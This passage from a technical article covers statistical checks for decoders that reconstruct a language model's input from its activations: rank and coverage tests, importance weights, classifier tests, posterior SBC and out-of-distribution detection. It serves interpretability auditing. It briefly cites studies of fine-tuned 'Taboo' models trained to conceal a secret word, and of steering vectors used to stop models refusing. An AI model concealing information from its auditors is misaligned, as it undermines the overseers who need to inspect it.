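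| Repair | Main cost | Half the right spread | Centre off at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large ensemble | Training many decoders | Still 59% | 99.9%, twice the correct width |
| Temperature of 4, applied to the whole distribution | One pass over a set of calibration pairs | 90%, the exact posterior | 90%, twice the correct width and still off-centre |
| Using the 99.9% interval as the 90% interval | Thousands of samples per activation | 90%, the correct interval | 90%, twice the correct width and still off-centre |

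The ensemble row assumes that the off-centre decoders make independent errors, which average out when the decoders are combined. Half-spread decoders that share the correct centre all return the same distribution, so combining them changes nothing. Therefore, if a second decoder disagrees with the first about the same activations by more than expected from their spreads, at least part of the problem is a wrong centre.

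More training data is usually the first thing to try. Deistler and colleagues also suggest changing the network architecture or the training settings. A scientific simulation can take hours to compute, but a new training pair for a decoder takes one forward pass of the target network, so most of the extra computation goes into training. New texts should help more than further passes over the old ones. Leonte and colleagues explain that a classifier trained repeatedly on a fixed data set can push its probabilities toward 0 and 1, and they avoid this by simulating new data throughout training. A decoder that memorizes its training texts would probably become overconfident in a similar way.

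An ensemble of five decoders takes five times as much compute to train and five times as much storage as a single decoder. Sampling is no slower, because the user can pick one decoder at random for each text and generate the whole text with it. To find the probability of a text, the user has to run all five decoders and average their probabilities, not the logarithms. Decoders that start from the same pretrained language model may share many errors, which would make the ensemble less useful than in the experiments by Hermans and colleagues.

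Another option is to train the decoder to be conservative. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* develops a method called balancing, which adds a penalty to the training loss. For a classifier that recognizes matching pairs, the penalty applies when the average output on matching pairs and the average output on mismatched pairs don't add up to 1. The resulting posteriors were often calibrated or underconfident. A decoder can supply such a classifier through *q*(*x* | *z*′) / (*q*(*x* | *z*′) + *p*(*x*)), where a reference language model approximates *p*(*x*). But with long texts this ratio will nearly always be close to 0 or 1, so the penalty may have little effect. When training data is scarce, the same thesis uses Bayesian neural networks, which average over many possible settings of the weights. That would take a lot of compute for a decoder the size of a language model.

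Tuning the temperature takes much less computation, because the tester can choose the value that gives the lowest loss on a set of calibration pairs without drawing any samples. Tuning works best when the decoder's distribution is too narrow by the same factor everywhere. Language models apply the temperature to each token separately, so the result won't match the table exactly, and a high temperature may produce garbled text. Tuning can also correct the coverage while making the lengths or harm scores worse, so the tester should repeat the rank tests afterwards.

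The last row of the table follows a suggestion by Hermans and colleagues to find the stated level whose sets actually have 90% coverage and relabel those as the 90% sets. For a badly overconfident decoder, that level may be so close to 100% that the tester needs thousands of samples to locate the set's boundary.

An auditor who cares about only a few quantities may need to correct only those. Cai and colleagues, whose interval-widening method is described in the previous section, say that correcting a whole high-dimensional distribution is generally impossible, so they aim only for correct intervals on one quantity at a time. In a standard example that combines results from eight schools, the correct posterior was about twice as wide as the approximate one, but they had to widen the intervals by a factor of about 2.5 because the intervals were also off-centre. The correction is itself uncertain.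 With 200 test cases, it usually changed the width of an already correct posterior, which needed no change, by less than 5%.

For yes/no properties, such as whether a text contains a name, the tester can fit a curve that converts the share of samples with the property into a better probability. Leonte and colleagues caution that Platt scaling, a popular S-shaped curve, cannot leave correct probabilities unchanged and sometimes makes calibration worse, so they use more flexible curves. None of these corrections changes the texts that the decoder generates, so they don't help an auditor who reads the samples directly.

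After any repair, the tester needs a fresh set of held-out pairs. Suppose someone tests ten repairs on 400 pairs each, and every repaired decoder's 90% sets actually cover 87%. If the chance errors are independent, the best of the ten will show about 89.6% coverage on average, and the tester will probably conclude that the repair worked. It is safest to divide the documents into three groups at the start: one for training, one for choosing and fitting repairs, and one that stays untouched until the final test. If the decoder fails that test and the tester repairs it again, the next test needs new documents because the third group is no longer fresh.

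## Checking the samples for a single activation

Rank and coverage tests average over many activations, but an auditor usually wants to interpret one. A decoder's 90% sets could contain the true input 90% of the time overall yet always miss it for 5% of activations, if they contain it for 94.7% of the rest. If unusual or harmful prompts produce that 5%, good average coverage doesn't show that the decoder is reliable on those prompts.

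*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for everyone under 25. Statisticians call the overall figure marginal coverage and the figure for one particular observation conditional coverage.

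### What held-out pairs cannot guarantee

No number of held-out pairs can guarantee conditional coverage unless the tester assumes something about how inputs relate to activations. The relationship could change abruptly at the activation of interest, and data from elsewhere would not show it. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem to this effect, which they credit to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, for methods that learn from data to predict a range for some number. If such a method has the stated conditional coverage for every possible distribution of the data, its ranges have infinite expected width at almost every point.

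The theorem does not apply to points that recur. In the four-prompt world, activation *a* occurs half the time, so a tester can collect examples of it. Activations with continuous noise never repeat exactly. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) states that, for continuous data, a method with this guarantee "must produce a trivial prediction set".

Weakening the requirement slightly doesn't help much. A tester might want 90% coverage within every group that makes up at least 1% of activations, however someone defines the group. One way to get this is to use sets with 99.9% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would make up at most 10% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method does substantially better than this crude approach.

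Guarantees become possible when the tester fixes a small number of groups in advance, such as activations from legal texts and activations from code. Groups defined as "all activations within some distance of a given one" form a much larger family. Another of the paper's theorems shows that, in 5,120 dimensions, a tester with fewer than about 2,560 held-out pairs can't improve on the crude solution for that family. The paper's own method gives efficient ranges only with far more data. For groups of at least 10%, its condition requires well over 10 million pairs, apart from an unspecified constant.

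These theorems assume that the tester has only the pairs. Someone testing a decoder can also run the target network on any text and see how well the text fits the activation in question, which allows several checks that are more direct.

### Re-encoding

Re-encoding, which measures how far each sample's activation lies from the observed one, takes the least computation. If each of the observed activation's 5,120 numbers has noise of standard deviation *σ*, the true input's activation lies between 70.2*σ* and 72.9*σ* from the observed one 95% of the time. Averaged over activations, the same is true of samples from a correct decoder. A sample at 80*σ* is almost certainly invalid, because its likelihood is about 10²⁷⁸ times lower than that of a text at the typical distance. Samples consistently closer than 70*σ* are also suspicious, since the decoder has probably fitted the noise.

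Huang and colleagues monitored training by measuring the share of samples within their threshold. For the letter-counting network, this share reached an average of 67.7% at temperature 1 across the places in the network where they recorded activations. The share varied from place to place, and they added training data for the places where it was low.

A tester can search by hand for valid texts that the decoder never generates. If every sample mentions a contract, the tester can write texts that don't and run them through the target network. An activation that closely matches the original would prove that the samples are incomplete. Huang and colleagues tried such counterexamples against their own interpretations, and all of them fell outside the threshold. This method can still miss valid texts that the tester doesn't think to try.

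### Enumeration

If the task is small enough, the tester can list every possible input and calculate the exact posterior. The target network needs to process each input only once, because the tester can store the activations and reuse them in every test. For a noisy activation *z*′, the tester computes *p*(*x*) *k*(*z*′ − *f*(*x*)) for every input, rescales the results to sum to one, and compares them with the decoder's probabilities.

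Huang and colleagues did part of this in their completeness check, using eight randomly chosen activations in their addition network. They plotted the decoder's log-probability for every input against the distance between that input's activation and the chosen one. Wrongly omitted inputs would have appeared at short distances and low probabilities, but that corner was empty in every plot. They repeated this at temperature 2, and again at temperature 1 with noise added to the activation, averaging each input's probability over 500 random noise draws.

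At temperature 1 without noise, the decoder's distribution was sometimes quite sharp, and inputs near the threshold could have low probabilities. Raising the temperature or adding noise made the probabilities more even. Some distant inputs also had high probabilities, which the researchers considered harmless because re-encoding filters them out.

Eight activations are not many, however, and the researchers judged the plots by eye without calculating the posterior.

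A tester can compare a few chosen texts even though nobody can list all the inputs to a large language model. For any two texts, the ratio of the decoder's probabilities should match the ratio of their values of *p*(*x*) *k*(*z*′ − *f*(*x*)). In the four-prompt world, the correct odds of prompt A to prompt B are 4 to 1, so a decoder that gives them 95% and 5%, or 19 to 1, is wrong. An auditor who worries about hidden instructions could take a sampled prompt, add such an instruction to a copy, and compare the two versions in this way.

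### Importance weights

The same comparison can cover all of the samples at once. Suppose the tester wants the posterior average of some quantity *g*(*x*), such as a harm score, but only has samples from the decoder. Multiplying and dividing by the decoder's probability gives

Σ *p*(*x* | *z*′) *g*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x* | *z*′) [*p*(*x* | *z*′) / *q*(*x* | *z*′)] *g*(*x*).

An average over the decoder's samples is therefore correct if each sample counts in proportion to the ratio in brackets. Apart from the factor 1/*p*(*z*′), which is the same for every text, Bayes' theorem turns this ratio into the weight

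*w* = *p*(*x*) *k*(*z*′ − *f*(*x*)) / *q*(*x* | *z*′).

As in the rank tests, a tester can compute all three factors using a reference language model, re-encoding, and the decoder's token probabilities. The tester must again sample at temperature 1, or the samples will not follow *q*.

If the decoder is correct, every sample has the same weight. The effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², is the usual measure of how uneven the weights are. It equals the number of samples when all the weights are equal and falls to about 1 when one weight dominates. For example, a decoder that gives prompts A and B 50% each for activation *a* produces weights of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for A and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for B. With 50 samples of each, the effective sample size is about 74, and the weighted share of A is the correct 80%.

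The effective sample size can be misleading, because the samples may not yet include the rare texts with enormous weights. A second diagnostic, Pareto *k̂* (unrelated to the noise kernel *k*), estimates how likely such weights are. The tester fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights. Its shape parameter is *k̂*, and a higher value means a heavier tail. If *k̂* is above 0.5, the variance of the weights is infinite, and if it is above 1, their average is infinite too.

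In *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024) use this diagnostic to decide when to trust a neural network's posterior samples. They first quickly screen for unusual data sets. For those flagged, they draw 2,000 samples, smooth the largest weights with the fitted distribution, and accept the reweighted samples if *k̂* is at most 0.7. With fewer than 2,000 samples the limit is lower, for example 0.5 for 100. Above the limit, the number of samples needed for a reliable answer quickly becomes impractical.

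Li and colleagues tested the workflow on four problems with 3 to 10 unknown parameters, including mouse behaviour experiments and human decision times. Reweighting produced acceptable samples for 55% to 93% of the flagged data sets, depending on the problem. The accepted samples were nearly as accurate as those from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slower method with stronger guarantees. Li and colleagues used that method for the data sets that still failed, but there is no equally well-established fallback for text.

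A low *k̂* shows that reweighting can probably correct the samples, which is a weaker property than calibration. In the Gaussian example, a decoder with a fraction *r* of the right spread has a theoretical *k* of 1 − *r*². At half the right spread, *k* is 0.75, just over the limit. At 60%, *k* is 0.64, so the decoder would usually pass even though its 90% interval contains the truth only 68% of the time. A decoder with twice the right spread passes easily, with an effective sample size of about 66% of the actual number of samples.

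Li and colleagues expect an undertrained network's distributions to be too broad rather than too narrow, because training on pairs heavily penalizes giving true values a low probability. But in their coverage study, Hermans and colleagues found that every algorithm they tested was overconfident in at least some cases. Li and colleagues' argument also does not apply to decoders trained with reinforcement learning.

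Long texts are a bigger problem. If the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed, an error of 0.1 nats per token leaves an effective sample size of about 3 per million samples for a text of 64 tokens, compared with 20% for a text of 8 tokens. Errors in the reference model's estimate of *p*(*x*) also make the weights uneven, so a poor result for a long text may have little to do with the decoder. Importance weighting probably works best on short texts, or on a few candidates that differ in a single phrase.

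### When half the posterior is missing

Equal weights do not prove that the samples are complete. For example, suppose 20 texts fit an activation equally well, 10 in English and 10 in French. Each has a prior probability of one in a million, so the correct posterior gives each 5%. If the decoder never produces French and gives each English text 10%, its samples all have equal weights but miss half of the posterior.

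If the kernel value is set to 1 for all 20 texts, every sample has a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵. With 2,000 samples, the effective sample size is 2,000, the maximum possible, and the weights have no tail. Reweighting changes nothing, so the tester concludes that the input is certainly in English when the correct probability is 50%.

The only clue is the average weight, which should equal *p*(*z*′) = 20 × 10⁻⁶ = 2 × 10⁻⁵ but is half that. To notice this, the tester would need a separate estimate of *p*(*z*′), for example by averaging the kernel over random texts from the corpus. Even in this easy case, estimating *p*(*z*′) to within 10% would take about 5 million texts.

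On a held-out pair, the tester can instead add the known true input to the samples and compute its weight. The true input will be in French half the time. Language models rarely give a text a probability of exactly zero, so suppose the decoder gives each French text a probability of one in a billion. When the true input is French, its weight is 10⁻⁶/10⁻⁹ = 1,000, which is 100 million times the weight of any sample, and the effective sample size of the 2,001 texts drops to about 1.

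With ten held-out pairs, the tester would detect this fault 99.9% of the time. If only 1% of the posterior were missing, the tester would need about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing a text from the missing part. For less extreme errors, the tester can rank the true input's weight among the samples' weights. This amounts to a rank test on the quantity that Modrák and colleagues proved is enough to detect every error.

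An auditor who has the prompt behind the activation can make this comparison on the case under study. Choosing cases by their text usually makes even a perfect decoder look wrong. Comparing weights avoids this problem because a perfect decoder gives every possible text the same weight. In the four-prompt world, that weight is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for prompt A and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for prompt B, even though B is rarer. An auditor without the prompt can only test candidate prompts, such as French translations of the samples.

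### Local classifier tests

Another approach is the local coverage test described by Deistler and colleagues, which learns how coverage varies with the observation. For a decoder, the tester could record whether the true input in each held-out pair falls inside the decoder's 90% set, then train a model to predict this from the activation. The model's prediction for a new activation estimates the coverage there.

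Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues (2023), in *L-C2ST*, do something similar with the classifier test. Applied to a decoder, their method has five steps:

1. For each held-out pair, draw one sample from the decoder given the same activation.
2. Train a classifier on the true and sampled texts, together with their activations, to estimate the probability *d* that a text is the true input.
3. Draw new samples for the activation under study, and average (*d* − ½)² over them.
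4. Shuffle the labels "true" and "sampled" at random, retrain the classifier, and recompute the average. Repeat this many times.
5. Reject the decoder at this activation if the original average is higher than, say, 95% of the shuffled ones.

The tester doesn't need to know the true input for the activation being checked. The best possible classifier returns *d* = *p*(*x* | *z*′) / (*p*(*x* | *z*′) + *q*(*x* | *z*′)). This is ½ for every text exactly when the decoder is correct at *z*′. Linhart and colleagues prove that with this classifier and unlimited samples, the average in step 3 is zero if and only if the decoder's distribution equals the posterior.

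Unlike importance weights, this test can detect missing texts from the samples alone. Each English text in the example has a posterior probability of 5% and a decoder probability of 10%, so the best classifier gives it *d* = 5/(5 + 10) = 1/3. The average in step 3 is then 0.028 instead of zero. But the classifier can only detect that French texts are missing if it was trained on the same fault at similar activations, so the test relies on the kind of smoothness that nobody can guarantee.

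In experiments on a problem with two unknown parameters and two observed numbers, a version of the test detected a poorly trained posterior every time with 2,000 calibration pairs, while a local coverage test needed 5,000. On a harder problem with eight observed numbers, the test statistic fell much faster with additional training than that of a classifier with access to the true posterior. That classifier still rejected every posterior at least 90% of the time, so the test was probably missing real errors. An activation has thousands of numbers, which could make such errors much harder to detect.

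The paper's main application, a model of brain activity with four parameters and signals of 1,024 numbers, is more encouraging. The researchers trained a network on 50,000 simulations and tested it on another 10,000. Rank tests on the individual parameters found nothing wrong. A coverage test on all four together revealed an error but not where it occurred. They then ran the local test on nine signals that differed only in one parameter, the gain, which ranged from −20 to 20. The test statistic was lowest near a gain of zero and rose toward both extremes.

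For a gain of 10, they coloured a plot of the samples by the classifier's output and could see which values the network produced too often. Its samples were too high in two parameters, too low in the gain, and too spread out. A tester could similarly sort a decoder's samples by *d* and read those at either end, which might be more useful to an auditor than the p-value.

Linhart and colleagues used a faster variant, but it requires an invertible network, so it does not apply directly to a decoder that writes text. In the general version, each shuffle requires training another classifier, which takes a lot of computation if the classifier is a language model. Li and colleagues warn that the results can be very sensitive to the classifier's design and training. It is sensible to check first that the classifier's probabilities are well calibrated on fresh pairs.

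### Posterior SBC

Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior SBC*, adapt the rank test to a single observation by using the posterior in place of the prior. For a decoder and an observed noisy activation *z*₁, the steps are:

1. Draw a text *x*′ from the decoder given *z*₁.
2. Run *x*′ through the target network and add fresh noise to get a second activation, *z*₂.
3. Draw samples from the decoder given both *z*₁ and *z*₂.
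4. Rank *x*′ among these samples on a test quantity.
5. Repeat from step 1, always with the same *z*₁, and check that the ranks are uniform.

The reasoning is the same as for the ordinary rank test. If *x*′ is a draw from the correct posterior given *z*₁, and *z*₂ comes from *x*′, then *x*′ is also a draw from the correct posterior given both activations. The tester does not need the true input. If the decoder samples incorrectly in step 1 or step 3, the two distributions will usually differ.

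In the Gaussian example, the correct posterior given two noisy activations has a standard deviation of 1/3. If the decoder's spread is half the correct value at both steps, the 90% interval in step 3 contains *x*′ about 72% of the time. The decoder's actual coverage is 59%, so the test detects the overconfidence but understates it.

In the first of three case studies, Säilynoja and colleagues use a statistical model of 50 groups with five observations each, which a programmer can write in two mathematically equivalent ways. The ordinary rank test found no problem with either version in 500 trials. Posterior SBC showed that one version failed on data where the groups differed a lot, and the other on data where they hardly differed. Each error was confined to a small part of the prior, so averaging over the whole prior had hidden it.

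The second study had the opposite result. The researchers fitted a predator–prey model to records of hare and lynx pelts from 1900 to 1920. The ordinary rank test indicated a calibration problem, but the problem came from combinations of parameters that the records ruled out, and posterior SBC found good calibration for the real data. Posterior SBC was also faster, taking 2.5 hours for 500 trials, while the ordinary test took 6.5 hours for 250. An auditor could likewise find that a decoder with poor average calibration is reliable for the activation being checked.

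The third study is the closest to activation decoding because it uses amortized neural networks. The researchers trained one network for each of two models of human decision-making, and both networks passed the ordinary rank test. On two real data sets, posterior SBC showed at most minor problems with the first network, but the second was badly miscalibrated on both for one parameter, the average time people take to encode what they see.

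Passing is necessary but not sufficient for a correct posterior, as Säilynoja and colleagues acknowledge. They think it very unlikely that a biased method would stay consistent when it receives more data. But a decoder could plausibly do so if its training corpus contained no French. It could be exactly right for an English-only prior, and would then generate only English texts in steps 1 and 3 and pass every time. As in the ordinary rank test, the test quantities should include the likelihood, to catch a decoder that returns the prior.

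Step 3 is the main practical difficulty, because a decoder must condition on two activations at once. The neural networks in the third study could do the equivalent because the researchers had trained them on data sets of 50 to 150 observations, along with the size of each set. The decoder of Huang and colleagues takes one activation, which each layer can attend to as an extra item alongside the text. A second activation could be added in the same way, but the decoder would need new training on pairs of noisy activations from the same text.

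Step 3 can be simpler when the noise is normal and has the same variance each time. The average of *z*₁ and *z*₂ then contains all the information about the text in the two activations, and its noise has a standard deviation of *σ*/√2 instead of *σ*. A decoder that takes an activation and its noise level as inputs could therefore perform step 3 using the average, provided it was trained on a range of noise levels and not only on clean activations or at one fixed level.

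The following table compares the checks. Costs are for one activation unless stated otherwise.

| Check | Failure it detects | Failure it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding | Samples that do not fit the activation | Missing texts and wrong proportions among texts that fit | One pass of the target network per sample |
| Enumeration | Any wrong probability, if the tester computes the exact posterior | Errors on activations or tasks outside the test | One target-network pass per possible input, plus one decoder pass per input for each activation |
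| Importance weights | Wrong proportions among the sampled texts | Texts that the decoder never samples | Re-encoding, plus scoring each sample with the decoder and a reference model |
| Importance weights with the true input | Missing texts, when the true input is one of them | Missing texts that are not the true input | One more text to score, but the tester must know the true input |
| L-C2ST | Any error that the classifier has learned to recognize, including missing texts | Errors that are too subtle, or unlike those at other activations | Thousands of held-out pairs and repeated classifier training, shared across activations |
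| Posterior SBC | Sampling that is inconsistent once the decoder receives a second activation | Errors that amount to using a different prior | Thousands of samples, and a decoder that can combine two activations |

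## Detecting activations the decoder was not trained for

Rank and coverage tests use held-out pairs from an assumed process: texts from a known corpus, run through the decoder's target network, with noise from a chosen kernel. A decoder can pass every test and still be wrong about the activation an auditor cares about, because the tests can't show that this activation came from the same process. If it did not, the decoder's assumptions are misspecified.

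In the Gaussian example, inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a correct decoder's 90% interval is 0.8*z*′ ± 0.74. Suppose the auditor now uses inputs from a new source with mean 6 and the same standard deviation. For an input of 6 with zero noise, the decoder's interval is 4.06 to 5.54, which excludes the true value. A decoder trained on the new source would return 5.26 to 6.74.

The decoder in this example still applies its old prior correctly, but a real decoder might not. Kühmichel and colleagues contrast neural networks with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which returns the posterior for the assumed model whenever it converges, even if the model describes reality badly. On unfamiliar data, a neural network can instead return something that is not a posterior under any coherent set of assumptions.

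Under the usual definition, a model is misspecified if no parameter value could have produced the observed data. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition that also covers the prior. The network learns from data generated by the prior and the simulator together, so a wrong prior can harm it as much as a wrong simulator.

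### New texts, changed networks and artificial activations

| What has changed | Example | Does a correct posterior exist? | Can the tester make new labelled pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The texts | Legal prompts, with a decoder trained on web pages | Yes, once the tester chooses a new input prior | Yes, by running the same network on new texts |
| The network | A fine-tuned model, with a decoder trained on its base model | Yes, using the fine-tuned network's activations | Yes, by running the fine-tuned network |
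| The activation itself | A steered, averaged or subtracted vector | Not for an ordinary input | Only if the tester redefines the unknown |

An auditor with a network's weights can run it on any text and record the activation, so they can repeat the calibration tests on new labelled pairs when the texts or the network change. Most scientists can't generate new labelled pairs from reality. An epidemiologist, for example, can't restart a real epidemic with a known infection rate. The auditor's main difficulty is choosing the texts, because someone looking for unknown behaviour may not know what kind of prompt to try.

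If only the texts change, the posterior is still proportional to *p*(*x*) *k*(*z*′ − *f*(*x*)), with a new prior *p*(*x*). Some decoders work quite well on new texts. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained their decoder only on English web text and on directions from an English sparse autoencoder, then tested it on 21 other languages and domains, including program code and mathematics. In 12 of these, its samples matched the activations better than the best text from a search through 10 million tokens of the same domain. Karvonen and colleagues found that activation oracles could answer questions from seven classification data sets held out of training. These results concern similarity and accuracy, so the decoders could still be overconfident on the new texts.

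If the network is fine-tuned, the formula must use the fine-tuned network's activations in place of *f*(*x*). In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) measured how well natural language autoencoders (NLAs) work after this change. They applied NLAs trained on four models to 20 fine-tuned copies of each model, each with its own secret word for the Taboo task.

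An activation's shift here is the squared distance between the original and fine-tuned models' activations for the same text, after rescaling both to a fixed length. A shift of 1 equals the typical spread of the original model's activations on neutral prompts. The measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 when the NLA rebuilds an activation perfectly from its description.

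| Model | Median shift, Taboo prompts | Change in variance explained, Taboo prompts | Median shift, neutral prompts | Change in variance explained, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | 0.088 | +0.091 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | 0.097 | +0.045 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | 0.101 | +0.048 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | 0.177 | −0.075 |

Fine-tuning moved activations three to five times as far on Taboo prompts as on neutral ones, so a test on ordinary text would have understated the change. The size of the shift only roughly predicts how much the NLA degrades. Gemma-3-27B's activations moved far with little degradation, while Llama's NLA degraded more per unit of shift than the others. Heavier retraining of the model can make its NLA unusable, as happened when the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was applied to Qwen2.5-Coder, a version trained further on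 over 5.5 trillion tokens, many of them code.

A decoder that transfers well may still infer the input incorrectly. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied unchanged NLAs to 12 Taboo models that each concealed the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The NLAs' output included the concealed word at 14% to 27% of token positions. At positions where the three copies of a model, each concealing a different word, had read identical text, the output included the right copy's word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time.

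None of the prompts contained these words, so the words in the NLAs' descriptions must have come from the activations. An auditor wants descriptions to include such information. But if an input generator wrote "moon" into its samples at those positions, the samples would be wrong about the input, and a calibration test on the fine-tuned model would count that as an error even though it reveals the secret.

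### Activations that no text produces

Researchers often steer a model by adding a vector to its activations, for example to stop it from refusing requests. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered activation almost surely matches no prompt's natural activation. Because the number of prompts up to a given length is finite, their activations are isolated points in a space of thousands of dimensions, and a steering vector would have to be exactly right to move one onto another. The proof extends the argument by Nikolaou and colleagues that two prompts almost never share an activation. It covers random steering vectors and the common kind made by subtracting the average activation of one set of prompts from that of another.

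Mishra and colleagues also tried Nikolaou and colleagues' token-by-token search on steered activations in three small language models. No candidate token matched, even at the first position. When they took the nearest token at each position instead, they usually got back the original prompt, which did not produce the steered behaviour.

The theorem is about exact matches, so it also applies to a natural activation with random noise added. Whether a steered activation is a problem for a decoder therefore depends on how large the shift is compared with the noise. The posterior formula returns an answer no matter how far the activation is from the prompts' activations. Suppose again that the four prompts have one-number activations, with A and B at 0, C at 1 and D at 3, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If someone steers prompt A's activation from 0 to 6, the formula gives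 almost 100% to D, "Write a poem", because D is the closest match. The percentage is meaningless because D did not produce the activation.

A tester who knows the steering vector *v* can instead ask which prompt the network was processing before *v* was added. The posterior over prompts is then proportional to *p*(*x*) *k*(*z*′ − *v* − *f*(*x*)), and adding *v* to ordinary activations provides labelled pairs. The unknown would have to be a set of texts for an average of many activations, or a pair of texts for a difference between two.

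### Measuring how unusual an activation is

The simplest test computes a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the average of the training data while allowing for the spread in each direction. For a summary *s* of the activation, it is

*D* = √[(*s* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*s* − *μ*)],

where *μ* and *Σ* are the mean and covariance of the same summary over the training activations. The summary could be the activation itself or a shorter vector computed from it. Li and colleagues use this as the quick screen in their workflow. They flag a data set if its distance is greater than that of 95% of the training data, so about 5% of ordinary cases trigger a false alarm.

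For example, if two coordinates have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.9, the points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are at the same straight-line distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. For Gaussian data, the 95% limit is about 2.4, so the test flags only (2, −2), whose coordinates have opposite signs despite the positive correlation.

The test is much weaker in high dimensions. Suppose activations are Gaussian with 5,120 dimensions and a fine-tune moves them by ten standard deviations in one direction. A test on the full activation flags only about a quarter of them, because random variation in the other directions hides the change. A test on ten summaries that include the altered direction would flag essentially all of them, but the tester has to choose the right summaries. The tester should also compare activations from similar token positions. Torrielli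 and colleagues note in their study of token positions that activations at opening tokens and delimiters concentrate in a few coordinates. Mixing these activations with the rest would distort the covariance.

Averaged vectors cause the opposite problem. In the same Gaussian example, a typical activation has a distance of about 72, while an average of 100 independent activations has a distance of about 7. A rule that flags only large distances accepts the average even though it is nothing like a real activation, so the tester should also flag unusually small distances.

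A density model can represent more complicated distributions than a mean and covariance can. The tester fits a distribution *p̂*(*a*) to the training activations and flags an activation if −log *p̂*(*a*) is higher than for, say, 95% of held-out activations. If *p̂* is Gaussian, this is equivalent to the Mahalanobis test. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) fits a diffusion model to language model activations and suggests that a high loss under this model might flag unusual ones, but leaves that for future work. The model treats each token separately, so it would miss an unusual sequence of individually ordinary activations. An averaged vector can again go undetected, since the centre of a distribution may have a high density even if no real activation lies near it.

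### Comparing groups of activations

An auditor with several activations from the same source can test them together. Schmitt and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two groups through the similarity of their members:

MMD² = E[*κ*(*s*, *s*′)] + E[*κ*(*t*, *t*′)] − 2E[*κ*(*s*, *t*)].

Here *s* and *s*′ come from the training distribution, *t* and *t*′ come from the new source, and *κ* is a similarity score that falls as two points move apart. (Statisticians also call *κ* a kernel, but it is unrelated to the noise kernel.) If the average similarity is 0.6 within each group and 0.5 between them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. With the Gaussian similarity scores they use, MMD² is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

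The method computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) on summaries that a neural network learns as it is trained to infer the parameters. An extra term in the training loss pushes the summaries of the training data toward a standard Gaussian distribution, which makes outliers easier to recognize. To set the alarm threshold, the method repeatedly draws groups of the same size as the one being tested from the training simulator and records how large the MMD becomes by chance.

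In one experiment, they inferred five parameters of human decision-making from reaction times, then replaced 10% of the observations with very fast guesses, very slow responses or both. They compared the network's posterior with one from Markov chain Monte Carlo, again using MMD.

| Contamination | Error in the posterior | Discrepancy in the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
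| Fast and slow responses | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

The discrepancy ranked the four cases in the same order as the error did, and computing it does not require the correct posterior. This is encouraging, but the error is measured against the posterior for the assumed model, which is wrong about contaminated data.

They also tested a model of the early COVID-19 pandemic in Germany against data from three altered versions. With a single time series and a 5% false alarm rate, the test detected the alterations 99.8%, 79% and 63% of the time. With five series, it detected essentially all of them. The real German data did not trigger an alarm. An auditor with only one suspicious activation is in a position like the single-series case, where detection is less reliable. Five activations from one conversation would provide less information than five from separate conversations.

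Detection depends heavily on the choice of summaries. In an example with two unknown averages, a network with two summaries detected a wrong prior but missed changes in the simulator's spread and noise. A network with four summaries detected all of these. The changes that the smaller network missed did little harm to its estimates, probably because it had discarded the information they affected, while the larger network's estimates got worse.

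It therefore makes sense to test both the raw activation and the internal summary the decoder computes from it. If only the raw activation is unusual, the summary may leave out the part that changed. The decoder's samples would then look normal, but the missing part might be exactly what the auditor wants to know about.

### Poor matches and disagreement between decoders

Re-encoding the samples gives a more direct warning when all their activations lie unusually far from the observed one. Either the decoder has failed to find texts that fit, or no text fits. An auditor who has the prompt can often tell which by running it through the supposed target network. If the prompt reproduces the activation to within the expected noise, the decoder failed to find a text that fits. If it doesn't, someone may have steered the activation or changed the weights. For a fine-tuned model, re-encoding must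 use the fine-tuned weights, because the base model can produce different activations for the same text.

Another approach is to train several decoders separately and compare their outputs. Kühmichel and colleagues suggest using such an ensemble to find out how much a result depends on training choices. For *K* decoders with probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₖ and average *q̄*, a suitable measure of disagreement is

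(1/*K*) Σⱼ E[log *q*ⱼ(*x* | *z*′) − log *q̄*(*x* | *z*′)],

where the average inside the sum is over texts from decoder *j*. The measure is zero when all the decoders agree and log *K* when their texts never overlap. If one decoder gives prompts A and B 80% and 20%, and another gives them 20% and 80%, the disagreement is 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. The tester can estimate it by having each decoder score the others' samples, then compare the result with typical values for held-out activations.

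Training does not make decoders agree on activations unlike any in the training data, so they may well give different answers there. But agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In the Gaussian example with a new source of inputs, five perfectly trained decoders would all centre their intervals on 4.8 when the true value is 6. The Mahalanobis test would detect a problem, because an activation of 6 is 5.4 standard deviations from the training mean.

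### Ordinary activations with different inputs behind them

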